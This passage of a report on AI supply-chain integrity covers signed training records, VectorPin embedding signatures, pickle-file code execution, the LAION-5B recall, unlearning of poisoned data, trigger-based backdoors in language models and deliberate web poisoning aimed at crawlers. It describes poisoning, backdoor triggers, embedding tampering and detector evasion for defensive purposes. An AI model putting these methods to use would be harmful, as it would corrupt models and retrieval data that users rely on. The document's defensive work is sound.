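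The gate checks the signatures, scans the files for malicious code and then allows, blocks or quarantines the artifact. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model whose files can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. Someone can then ask the publisher for a signature or convert the files to a safer format.

The paper contains a plan for testing the gate but no measurements. One planned measure is how often the gate stops harmless files, which may determine whether the idea works. Few dataset publishers sign anything, so a strict gate would quarantine nearly every public dataset, and staff might start approving them without checking.

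### What the verifier has to trust

| Evidence | What the verifier trusts | What a dishonest party could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed claims at a gate | The people or services that signed them | Sign a false account of the training |
| Atlas | Intel's hardware, the log operator and the expected digests | Alter work on the GPU, or data read after the check |
| The H100 system | Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, and the expected digests | Tamper physically with the machines |
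| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Give an example a false source or licence |

Neither hardware design covers physical attacks, such as connecting a device to a server's memory, or side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as timing. These are serious exclusions when the cloud provider is the suspect, because the provider has physical access to the machines.

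A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem, since a trainer who controls every machine still can't prove a false calculation. For now, hardware evidence is the more realistic choice for large models because it takes much less computation. Akgül and colleagues suggest using both, with protected hardware to show that the data-selection program is genuine and the proof to show that the arithmetic is correct. In their tests, the hardware added 3% to 6% to the running time.

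### Complete records of poisoned training

This evidence, like signatures and SLSA records, doesn't show that the data is harmless. Suppose the publisher of dataset B planted answers that make the model give dangerous advice whenever a question mentions brass fittings. Every check would still pass, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the company trained its model on the poisoned data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* acknowledges that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors.

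Defenders of provenance can reply that complete records make the investigation much shorter. Once someone notices the dangerous advice, the company can compare digests to rule out tampering at the hub or during training. It can then retrain the model three times, leaving out a different input each time. If the behaviour disappears only when dataset B is missing, the search narrows from 65,000 answers to 20,000. If one of 100 sources were poisoned, the company could find it in at most seven rounds by testing half of the remaining sources each time.

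C2PA's guidance would help when training happens in stages. It recommends a separate record for each saved version of a model, with the previous version and the training data listed as ingredients. If the backdoor is absent from one version and present in the next, the data used to train between the two is the obvious place to look.

The reply is convincing within limits. The search can't begin until someone notices the backdoor, and a well-made backdoor is visible only when its trigger is present. Retraining is affordable for a small fine-tuning set but very expensive for a large model. The company must also have kept the original files.

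### Publishers who won't name their sources

Many publishers don't want to reveal their data because it may contain personal information, give competitors useful ideas or expose the publisher to copyright claims. Atlas lets a company encrypt its files and limit who can see them, and the records need only contain digests. But a digest can still reveal that a company used a public dataset, because anyone can download dataset B, compute its digest, c25e…, and search the records for it. A company that wants to keep its sources secret therefore also has to restrict access to the records.

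Akgül and colleagues' method has a private mode that hides more. They trained a program to guess from the proofs whether a particular example was in a batch, and it did no better than chance. An auditor can still ask for totals, such as the amount of medical text, without seeing any examples. But the manifest of training rules lists the sources and their licences. To hide them, a publisher would have to publish only the manifest's digest, and users couldn't compare the sources with a deny-list.

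*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a system in which a separate authority keeps a collection of approved datasets, and each answer from a model comes with a proof that the model was trained on one of them. The user sees neither the data nor the weights, so they rely entirely on the authority's judgement of which datasets to approve.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to respond when a source turns out to be poisoned. The company can search its records, but its customers have to wait for a warning the company may be reluctant to give. An independent auditor with confidential access to the full records could warn customers, provided the auditor searches the records again each time someone reports a bad source.

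## VectorPin: signing embeddings and embedding files

VectorPin is a format for signing embeddings one at a time. Wanger (2026) proposed it in *VectorSmuggle* to protect the databases that AI systems search for relevant documents. OpenSSF Model Signing can already cover a whole embedding file, but these databases change constantly and each search returns only a few records. If every embedding has its own signature, a program can check the records it receives without reading the rest.

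### Three kinds of embeddings

Suppose the repairs company stores its 5,000 written answers in a database, each with an embedding. When a customer asks about a dripping tap, the software computes an embedding of the question, finds the closest stored embeddings and passes their answers to the language model. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An intruder who alters a stored embedding could make its answer appear for unrelated questions or stop it from appearing. An insider could also hide confidential data in the embeddings and carry it out in a backup. Wanger studied this last threat.

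Pretrained word vectors are another kind of embedding file. A publisher computes an embedding for each word in a vocabulary from a large collection of text, and other developers build models on the resulting file. Altering one word's entry or poisoning the text before the publisher computes the vectors could affect all of those models. These files rarely change, so one signature on the whole file works well.

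The third kind adds a concept to an image generator using *textual inversion*. This technique trains an embedding on a few pictures of a face or a drawing style, so that an existing generator can produce that face or style. The file can be tiny, since 768 numbers of 4 bytes each take up 3 kilobytes.

People share these files online, and Hugging Face's Diffusers library can load them directly from the company's hub. By default, the library fetches the current version, so anyone who takes over the publisher's account can change what later users receive. Users can avoid this by requesting a fixed version, but they still have to generate images to find out what the embedding produces.

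### Files that run code when opened

Opening some embedding files can also run an attacker's code. Python programmers often save data with *pickle*, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding the data. Those instructions can make Python load and call functions, including ones that run system commands. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) quotes the warning in Python's documentation: "Only unpickle data you trust." Software can restrict which functions a pickle file may call, but Trail of Bits found that attackers can almost always get around the restrictions.

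A malicious file may still work normally. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that prints a message when opened and then returns the expected data. The security company Rapid7 found model files on Hugging Face that ran hidden commands to download and start other programs.

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, leaves out the instructions that pickle files contain. A safetensors file has a plain header that describes the data, followed by the raw numbers. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the header can't exceed 100 megabytes, which stops a malformed file from using up the computer's memory. Hugging Face and two partners paid for an outside security audit, which found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

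A user needs both a safe file format and a signature, because a safe format doesn't make the numbers trustworthy and a signed pickle file can still be unsafe to open. Any hidden code in a pickle file runs during loading, so the user should check the signature before opening the file.

### What a pin contains

VectorPin attaches a small signed record, called a *pin*, to each embedding. VectorPin's documentation gives an example with the text "hello" and the three-number vector (1.0, 2.0, 3.0). Real embeddings are much longer, often with hundreds or thousands of numbers. In the paper's version of the format, the pin would look like this:

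| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Format version | 1 |
| Embedding model | test-model |
| Digest of the source text | 2cf24dba… |
| Digest of the vector | SHA-256 of the 12 bytes shown below |
| Number type | f32 (32-bit) |
| Number of values | 3 |
| Time | 2026-05-05T12:00:00Z |
| Key name | demo |
| Signature | 64 bytes |

Two more fields are optional. One holds a digest of the embedding model itself, and the other holds any extra details the signer wants to add.

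The digests only work if every program turns the same text and numbers into the same bytes. A 32-bit number takes up four bytes, and computers can store those four in either order. VectorPin puts the least significant byte first, so 1.0 is always 00 00 80 3f and never 3f 80 00 00. The vector digest is then

vector digest = SHA-256(bytes(*v*₁) ‖ bytes(*v*₂) ‖ … ‖ bytes(*v*ₙ))

Text needs a similar rule because a computer can store the "é" in "café" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two look identical on screen. VectorPin converts both to the same form before hashing. It keeps other differences, so "hello" and "Hello" have different digests.

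The signer sorts the fields alphabetically, removes the spaces between them and signs the result with Ed25519, a widely used signature method. The signature covers everything except the key name and the signature itself. ThirdKey's *vectorpin 0.1.1*, the documentation for an early release, explains that a database can later rearrange the fields or add spaces without breaking the pin, because the checking software sorts the fields and removes the spaces again before it checks the signature.

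### Changing one number

Suppose an intruder changes the second number in the example from 2.0 to 2.1:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 00 00 80 3f | 00 00 00 40 | 00 00 40 40 |
| Altered | 00 00 80 3f | 66 66 06 40 | 00 00 40 40 |

The checking software first verifies the signature, which is still valid because the pin hasn't changed. It then hashes the 12 stored bytes. The result no longer matches the digest in the pin, so the software reports "vector tampered" and the program can reject the record.

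VectorPin gives each kind of failure its own name:

| Outcome | What would cause it in this example |
|---|---|
| OK | Nothing has changed |
| Vector tampered | The intruder changes 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Signature invalid | The intruder also puts the new digest in the pin |
| Unknown key | The intruder signs a new pin with a key that isn't on the user's list |
| Source mismatch | The stored text is now "Hello" |
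| Model mismatch | The user expected a different embedding model |
| Shape mismatch | The vector now has four numbers |
| Unsupported version | The software doesn't recognise the pin's format version |

The distinction helps because the failures call for different responses. Wanger suggests quarantining a record whose vector has changed, whereas a source mismatch may only mean that someone corrected the document and forgot to sign a new pin.

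The software checks the text, vector and model only if the calling program supplies them. Wanger suggests that a program could check just the signature during a search and leave the full check for a later audit, but the altered vector above would pass if only the signature were checked. The full check adds little time. ThirdKey's *VectorPin*, the page for the Python package, reports that the Rust version takes 42 microseconds on a laptop to fully check a vector of 3,072 numbers, and 22 microseconds to check the signature alone. At that speed, fully checking a million vectors would take 42 seconds.

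The text check matters most against poisoned answers. The language model receives the stored answer but not its embedding, so an intruder could leave the embedding unchanged and rewrite the answer to recommend something dangerous. A program that checked only the signature and embedding would accept the altered answer.

### Harmless changes that break a pin

A failed digest check doesn't show whether the cause was an attack or routine maintenance. To save space, a company might convert its embeddings from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. A stored 0.1 would become about 0.09998, which makes almost no difference to searches, but the vector would fail the check even after conversion back to 32 bits. Wanger's *hash.rs*, which computes the digests, doesn't accept 16-bit numbers. Converting from 32 bits to 64 is harmless because it adds no rounding, so the software can recover the original numbers exactly.

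Rescaling causes the same problem. Some search software rescales each vector to length 1, which would turn (1.0, 2.0, 3.0) into roughly (0.27, 0.53, 0.80). The direction stays the same, so a search that compares directions gives the same results, but the bytes change.

Compression affects pins in some databases but not others. Wanger tested the search library FAISS with a strong form of compression that replaces parts of each vector with entries from a fixed list. Otherwise unaltered vectors had a similarity to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, of 0.88 after eightfold compression and 0.76 after sixteenfold. Pins made before compression would therefore fail. The database Qdrant searches a compressed copy but returned the original numbers, so pins would still work there.

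Re-indexing breaks pins if it changes the vectors or the source text. Rebuilding the search index from the same vectors leaves pins valid. But companies often re-index because they switched to a new embedding model, which produces entirely different vectors. Even the same model can give slightly different final digits on another chip, because rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers. Splitting the documents into shorter passages also changes the source text.

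After any of these changes, the company has to sign new pins. If it signs whatever is in the database, it may give a valid pin to a vector that an intruder has altered. It should check the old pins first, convert only the records that pass, and then sign the converted vectors. When changing models, it should check the stored text and compute new embeddings from it.

### What detectors and databases miss

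Wanger also tested whether software could find altered vectors without relying on signatures. Wanger trained two standard statistical detectors on normal embeddings, then used them to score a mix of normal and altered ones. The test measured how often a detector rated a random altered vector as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The detectors scored as high as 1 on some alterations but missed one kind almost completely. For that kind, they scored between 0.496 and 0.508 on four openly available embedding models. The main collection had only 68 passages, so Wanger repeated the test with one of the models on two public collections totalling more than 26,000 passages. The scores were again about 0.5. These alterations also didn't affect search results, so users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

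The detectors did better when this kind of alteration hid larger amounts of data. They did much worse against an attacker who knew how they worked, and in some tests rated nearly every altered vector as more normal than the unaltered ones. Wanger concludes that detectors are useful as a first filter but not enough on their own.

These experiments tested the detectors on hidden data, so their scores may not apply to poisoned embeddings. An attacker hiding data tries to leave search results unchanged, while one promoting a bad answer has to change them. VectorPin works against both attacks because any change to an embedding's numbers changes the digest.

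In May 2026 Wanger also surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. None had a built-in way to check whether stored vectors had changed, screen new ones for anomalies or verify where they came from. Most could control who had access and encrypt connections. The survey didn't cover checks that customers build themselves, and vendors may have added features since.

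Wanger's explanation is that vector stores developed around search and recommendation systems, where the embeddings weren't confidential and few people expected attacks. Companies then began using the same products for private documents before anyone reconsidered the security.

### What a valid pin doesn't rule out

Wanger acknowledges four ways to get a bad record past VectorPin, and records of earlier steps would help with two of them.

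Someone who steals the signing key can make valid pins for any vector. Wanger advises keeping the key in a secure store that never releases it, and replacing it regularly. *Module verifier*, documentation for the second version of the format, describes an optional validity period for each key. The validity period limits the damage, but the design has no public log of signing times, so a thief may be able to backdate a pin.

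An attacker who controls the embedding service doesn't need to steal the key, because the service will sign whatever vector it produces. A signed record of the embedding step, with hardware evidence like that in Atlas, could show that the service had run an altered program. A separate machine could also recompute some of the embeddings to check for large differences.

Someone can also poison the source document before the service embeds it. The service then correctly embeds the poisoned text and signs the result. Wanger recommends in-toto records for the steps before embedding and C2PA records for the documents. These records would expose an intruder's edit to a repair guide before embedding, but not dangerous advice that the guide's own author wrote.

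Finally, an attacker can copy a record from one collection to another. The repairs company might keep a collection of dangerous answers for testing its safety filters. If an intruder copied one of those answers into the live database, along with its vector and pin, every check would return "OK". To prevent this, the signer can add the names of the collection and record to the pin's optional field, and the checking program has to compare them with the record's actual location. In the second version, supplying those names for the check is still optional.

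Naming the record doesn't stop an intruder from replacing a tradesperson's correction with the earlier, dangerous answer and its original vector and pin. The pin's timestamp would be old, but the first version of the format doesn't require software to reject old pins.

Pins also can't show that a record is missing. If an intruder deleted the answer about switching off the power, together with its vector and pin, all the remaining records would pass. To detect missing records, the company would need a signed manifest or Merkle tree for the whole collection. A program should at least reject any record without a pin, because otherwise an intruder could alter a vector and escape detection by deleting its pin.

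### Adoption and alternatives

VectorPin is one author's design and still at an early stage. According to PyPI's *recent updates for vectorpin* (2026), the first Python release came out on 7 May, the day after the paper. ThirdKey, which publishes the software, labels it "alpha" and offers trial connections to LanceDB, Chroma, Pinecone and Qdrant. The only system ThirdKey names as using the pins is Symbiont, which Wanger also wrote and which runs AI agents.

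ThirdKey describes a second version of the VectorPin format that is incompatible with the first, and its standard checking software rejects old pins unless the user turns on a special mode. Such changes are normal for new software, but they are a reason for caution with embeddings that a company expects to keep for years. Both versions use only Ed25519, which is not quantum-resistant.

VectorPin suits document-search embeddings better than word vectors or textual-inversion files, because its source field takes a piece of text. A word vector comes from an entire text collection, and a textual-inversion file comes from pictures. Publishers of these two kinds of file can sign them with OpenSSF Model Signing and list the training material in a separate provenance record.

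SolVec's *Verification Guide* describes a commercial alternative that covers a whole collection. The software builds a Merkle tree from the records and stores its root on Solana, a public blockchain, so a missing record would change the root. But according to the guide, the software hashes each vector's ID. If it doesn't also hash the vector's numbers, an intruder could change one from 2.0 to 2.1 without changing the root.

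Even if every record is genuine, a dishonest search service could leave out the best match and return a worse one with a valid pin. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the results came from a correct search of a fixed snapshot of the database. Producing a proof was up to 22 times faster than with a simpler design, and users can check each proof in milliseconds.

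Some owners also want to prove that a copied database is theirs. *Vector Database Watermarking* presents a way to do this by slightly changing selected vectors, which would break any existing pins on them. An owner who wants both protections has to add the watermark before signing the pins.

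## LAION-5B: withdrawing a published dataset and blocking its bad entries

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures, each with a caption. LAION released it in 2022 as a larger successor to LAION-400M, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset that month and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

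The problem was illegal images, and there is no sign that anyone planted them to change a model's behaviour. But a publisher who discovered data poisoning would face many of the same tasks, such as finding a few bad entries among billions and dealing with models already trained on them.

### Searching without viewing the images

Researchers may not legally search for such images themselves. Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, therefore relied on outside services and organisations to fetch and check the pictures, and described the process in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

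1. Thiel picked out the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches and weeded out false alarms.
3. Using the dataset's stored embeddings, Thiel looked for entries similar to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
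4. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that were not yet on any list, and the Canadian centre checked the likeliest ones.
5. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave Thiel access to digests of known images, to compare with digests in the dataset.

PhotoDNA accepts five queries a second by default. Checking all 5.8 billion links at that rate would take about 37 years, so Thiel had to narrow the search first.

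The study flagged 3,226 suspected entries, according to Gizmodo, and 404 Media reports that outside experts confirmed 1,008. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so people who downloaded the pictures earlier probably received more illegal images than the study could find. Thiel guessed they received two to five times as many.

LAION had tried to filter out such images with keywords and its own software. Thiel told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation while building the dataset, it could have removed every image those organisations already knew about.

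### Withdrawal and cleaning

LAION took down the dataset and the derived versions it knew of, and posted a notice urging other holders to delete their copies or remove the suspect material. It complained that it had heard about the study from a journalist only a day before publication. Thiel said the study began after an outside party noticed possible problems and couldn't get anyone to act.

To clean the dataset, LAION obtained lists of digests of known illegal images, and of the links to some of them:

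| Supplier | Digests supplied | Matching entries |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION gives a total of 2,236, presumably because the lists overlap. LAION's total is about one entry in 2.6 million.

LAION could do this by comparing two sets of digests, without opening any links, because it had computed digests of the images in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues warned about poisoning. Without those digests, it would have had to download the images again, and many had disappeared by then.

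If LAION had removed only the illegal entries, anyone could have compared the corrected list with the old one to get a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore also removed a far larger group of entries that its software rated as probably explicit and whose text looked suspicious. It removed about 65 million entries in all, or roughly 29,000 for every match. A stricter version leaves out 176 million.

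Someone with an old copy can download the new list and delete the pictures whose entries are no longer on it. They don't have to download the other 5.5 billion pictures again, or learn which of the deleted ones were illegal.

### What carries over to poisoned data

A deny-list worked for LAION-5B because each illegal picture is harmful by itself and specialist organisations had already collected millions of digests. Poisoned records may look normal and may do harm only in combination, so a deny-list can block them only after someone has traced a model's bad behaviour to them.

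Once found, poisoned records are easier to publicise than illegal material, because an investigator can usually publish the records or their digests without giving readers access to anything illegal. Holders can then delete exactly those records, and no publisher needs to remove 65 million entries to hide them. The drawback is that the attacker also learns which records the investigators found.

### Altered copies

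LAION matched images by cryptographic digest, which misses resized or edited copies, so the dataset may have contained more known abuse images, including altered copies, than the 2,236 LAION counted. Some of those copies were probably among the 65 million entries removed.

Perceptual hashes can find many altered copies. PhotoDNA's method is proprietary, but a simple version shrinks a picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Two pictures *a* and *b* match if

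*d*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *t*

where *d* is the number of the 64 digits that differ and *t* is a chosen limit. Resizing a photograph might change two digits, while an unrelated photograph might differ in 30. Cropping or rotating can change so many digits that the match fails. A higher limit catches more edited copies but also more unrelated pictures.

Even rare false matches add up in a dataset this large. Thiel called them unlikely but gave no rate. A system that wrongly flagged one picture in a million would flag 5,800 harmless pictures in LAION-5B, more than twice the number of entries LAION matched, so someone has to check the matches, as the Canadian centre did.

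Perceptual hashes are especially weak against backdoors. A small yellow sticker on a stop sign barely changes the hash's 64 digits, so a deny-list entry for the poisoned photograph would probably block the clean original as well. An attacker could also keep altering a poisoned picture until it no longer matched the entry.

### What an advisory needs

An advisory is a notice that tells users what is wrong with a product and which versions are affected. Suppose investigators find 300 poisoned answers in dataset B, the public set of 20,000 answers that the repairs company used. A useful advisory might contain:

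| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset and revision | Dataset B, release 2 |
| File digest | SHA-256, c25e… |
| Record digests | A list of 300, with the rule for computing them |
| Reason | Backdoor: dangerous advice when a question mentions brass fittings |
| Evidence | Test results from models trained with and without the 300 answers |
| Date | Issued 4 May, revised 11 May |
| Signature | Made with the issuer's key and entered in a public log |
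| Appeals | Where to dispute the finding, and the result of any dispute |

The file digest matches only exact copies of release 2, so it won't match the repairs company's merged file. The record digests can still identify the 300 answers there, as long as everyone puts each answer into the same standard form before hashing it.

The reason affects what users should do. They need to delete illegal images at once, but they may want to quarantine poisoned answers for an investigation. They can use the date to see whether their last check included this advisory. Re-LAION-5B, for example, reflects only what LAION's partners knew by July 2024.

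Evidence and appeals protect publishers from mistaken reports. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of them but removed them all as a precaution. Removing 399 links makes little difference to a dataset of 5.5 billion entries, but a small publisher could lose most of its users if a mistaken advisory named its whole dataset. The advisory's signature guards against a rival forging a warning in a trusted organisation's name.

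### Which models used this file?

Signed build records and bills of materials can both connect a file to whatever people made from it. Suppose a search of the available records finds these connections:

```
dataset B (c25e…) → merged.jsonl (2f4a…) → repairs-v1.jsonl (7d1c…)
                  → repairs model (58d9…) → plumbing model (a3c6…)

dataset B (c25e…) → home-tips set (b90d…) → tips model (4e18…)

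dataset A (81b0…) → quiz set (d417…) → quiz model (66fa…)
```

The search starts with every record that lists c25e… as an input, and finds the merged file and the home-tips set. It then looks for records that list either of those as an input, and continues until it finds no more. This identifies the repairs, plumbing and tips models. The plumbing model is included because its maker started from the repairs model, even though they never downloaded dataset B. The quiz model used only dataset A, so its owner doesn't need to do anything.

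This search finds models that *may* have learned the backdoor. The repairs company's filter might have deleted all 300 answers before training, which an investigator could check in its log of removed records. The search can also miss a model if records are missing. Without a record from the tips model's maker, for example, the search would stop at the home-tips set.

### AI bills of materials in 2026

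In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. They list 50 fields in seven groups. Ten of the fields describe a dataset, with details such as its digest, origin, processing steps and any other dataset it was derived from. The group calls these "minimum elements" but says none is mandatory.

Their dataset fields would support only part of a recall. They include the digest of a dataset file but not the hash function that produced it, although the model fields include both. Datasets also have no separate version field, and the field for known vulnerabilities refers to models and systems. The working group says a bill of materials isn't enough unless organisations connect it to security advisories and scanning tools.

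In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a list of optional fields can't serve as a minimum. They propose a shorter list that includes a dataset's version or date, its direct supplier and an "integrity reference". Because many datasets are too large or scattered to hash as a single file, this reference could instead be the digest of a signed manifest or the root of a Merkle tree.

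The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe datasets and their origins, and several companies sell tools for making such bills. The information is harder to get. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest model developers treat the sources of their training data as trade secrets. They want developers to mark such gaps as unknown instead of leaving them out.

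They also suggest that contracts or regulations require suppliers to know what is in their products and answer questions about it. A customer could then ask whether any model used c25e… without seeing the supplier's full list. Current transparency laws don't go that far. California and the EU require developers to publish summaries of their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). A summary might mention "public question-and-answer datasets", but nobody can search it for a digest.

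### Shared deny-lists and warnings to downloaders

No widely used deny-list of poisoned datasets seems to exist. The G7 guidelines mention advisories but don't name a source of them for datasets. Even for illegal images, LAION had to arrange access with each organisation, and it described a common service for researchers as something for the longer term.

It is unclear whether dataset hubs routinely warn people who have already downloaded a withdrawn dataset. In its account of the recall, LAION mentions a public notice but no individual messages. On Hugging Face, a user called mattmdjaga had to ask whether LAION had cleaned a derived dataset, in a thread titled *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?* A member of LAION replied that they believed a filter had removed as much as possible, but that LAION didn't seem to have all the digests it would need.

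A hub can't contact people who downloaded a file anonymously. Re-LAION-5B is easier to recall because users must submit their affiliation before downloading it, which gives LAION a record of who they are. No such record exists for files that users share with each other. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images in NudeNet, another image dataset, which a file-sharing site had offered since June 2019. The site removed the images after the centre sent a notice in 2025, but this didn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

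### Models already trained on the data

Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, not the dataset, and that people had probably built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Stanford study recommended withdrawing models of this kind that lacked safety measures. Runway, one of the companies behind version 1.5, later removed it from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect copies and derived models elsewhere.

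A developer who wants to repair a poisoned model can retrain it without the poisoned records. This works only if the developer has found enough of them. As Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out, any that remain can teach the new model the same backdoor. Researchers describe the share found as

*γ* = poisoned records identified ÷ all poisoned records

If the repairs company finds 240 of the 300 poisoned answers, *γ* is 0.8 and 60 remain unidentified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing repair methods get rapidly worse when *γ* falls below 0.8. If provenance records show that all the suspect answers came from dataset B, the company can avoid this problem by leaving out the whole dataset, including the 60 answers it hasn't identified, though it also loses 19,700 good answers.

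When the source is unknown, developers can try to trace the poison from its effects. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular output. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that starts with one picture the model gets wrong because of the poison. The method alters that picture and looks for training records whose estimated influence drops sharply, which happens consistently for poisoned records but not for clean ones. Retraining without those records removed the effects of three attacks on image models.

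### Whether unlearning removes poison

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records, without the cost of retraining. One common method reverses the training step described earlier:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *αg*ₜ

Unlearning adds the last term to the weights *θ*ₜ, whereas training subtracts it to reduce the model's error. Because *g*ₜ is calculated only from the poisoned records, adding the term raises the error on those records. *α* sets the size of the step. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies the method to models that summarise text. With about 1,000 detected records, it takes 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU and barely changes the quality of ordinary summaries.

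Unlearning that takes little compute is useful only if it removes the poison's effects, and it often doesn't. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. Each method received every poisoned record (*γ* = 1) and a fairly large amount of compute. No method could undo every kind of attack tested, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another. *MUBox* (2025) also found that results varied widely with the type of attack and its settings.

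Pawelczyk and colleagues included a test that can reveal traces of poison even when the model seems to behave normally. They added random noise *ξ* to some training pictures and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they computed for each picture

*I* = (*g* · *ξ*) ÷ (*ε*‖*g*‖)

where *g* is now the change to the original picture that would raise the model's error fastest, ‖*g*‖ is its length and *ε* is the strength of the noise. If the model has forgotten the noise, *g* and *ξ* are unrelated and the values of *I* average about zero. An average clearly above zero means that a trace remains.

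More recently, researchers have looked for ways to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with up to 8 billion parameters and eight kinds of backdoor. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger was followed by the normal continuation.

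This sometimes suppressed other backdoors too. In one model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant and then remove their own backdoor, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of other kinds.

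*BackFlush* (2026) uses a similar approach and reports better results. After treatment, triggers of several types worked only about 1% of the time, and the models kept about 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. These are the most encouraging figures so far, but the fixed-sentence results suggest the approach may not work on every backdoor. Researchers can measure success because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. A company with a suspect model usually doesn't know the trigger, so it can't run the same test.

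## Poison Fountain and the Pravda network: blocking hostile websites

LAION removed illegal pictures by matching their digests, which works only for pictures that someone has already identified. A deny-list can also block whole websites, including pages nobody has examined, so it is an obvious defence against sites that publish harmful text on purpose. Poison Fountain and the Pravda network are two well-known sources of such text, and both are hard to block completely.

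### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, supplies faulty text for website owners to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Its creators are anonymous, but according to Futurism, a source told The Register that they work for major US AI companies. They describe machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it by spoiling its training data.

Participants put links on their pages that crawlers follow but human visitors are unlikely to notice. Other programmers have written software that automates this. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for popular web forum software, fetches the faulty text, stores it for up to 24 hours and serves it from the forum's pages. Another program, *miasma 0.1.14*, relays the text through the site owner's server. By default, each page it serves contains five links back to the program, so a crawler that follows them keeps collecting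 more of the text.

A site's robots.txt file lists pages that crawlers are asked not to visit. The forum plugin adds the poisoned pages to that file by default, so only crawlers that ignore the file collect them.

Nobody outside the project seems to know how many sites take part or whether it has made any model worse. There is better evidence about a related Reddit group, whose members post false stories for AI systems to pick up. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). One of its favourite stories was that J.D. Vance had died of rabies. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI-written search results included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames both the posts and the software, which made false connections between its sources.

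### The Pravda network and the chatbot audits

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian articles in many languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024 and counted more than 190 sites. That year the network published over 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model. Few people seem to read the articles. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems, a tactic they call *LLM grooming*.

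NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested this in March 2025 by asking chatbots about false stories from the network. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test the following month. The think tank Demos studied claims from a different Russian propaganda organisation, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports. Two more audits appeared in late 2026: GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, and a much larger study that Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*

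| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories, ten chatbots | 33.5% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos | 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage, two models, 128 answers each | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, sometimes with a warning |
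| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, five models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

The results differ partly because GDI counted answers that repeated a claim even if they then questioned it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. That is about 20% and 34% of all their answers, much closer to NewsGuard's figure. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

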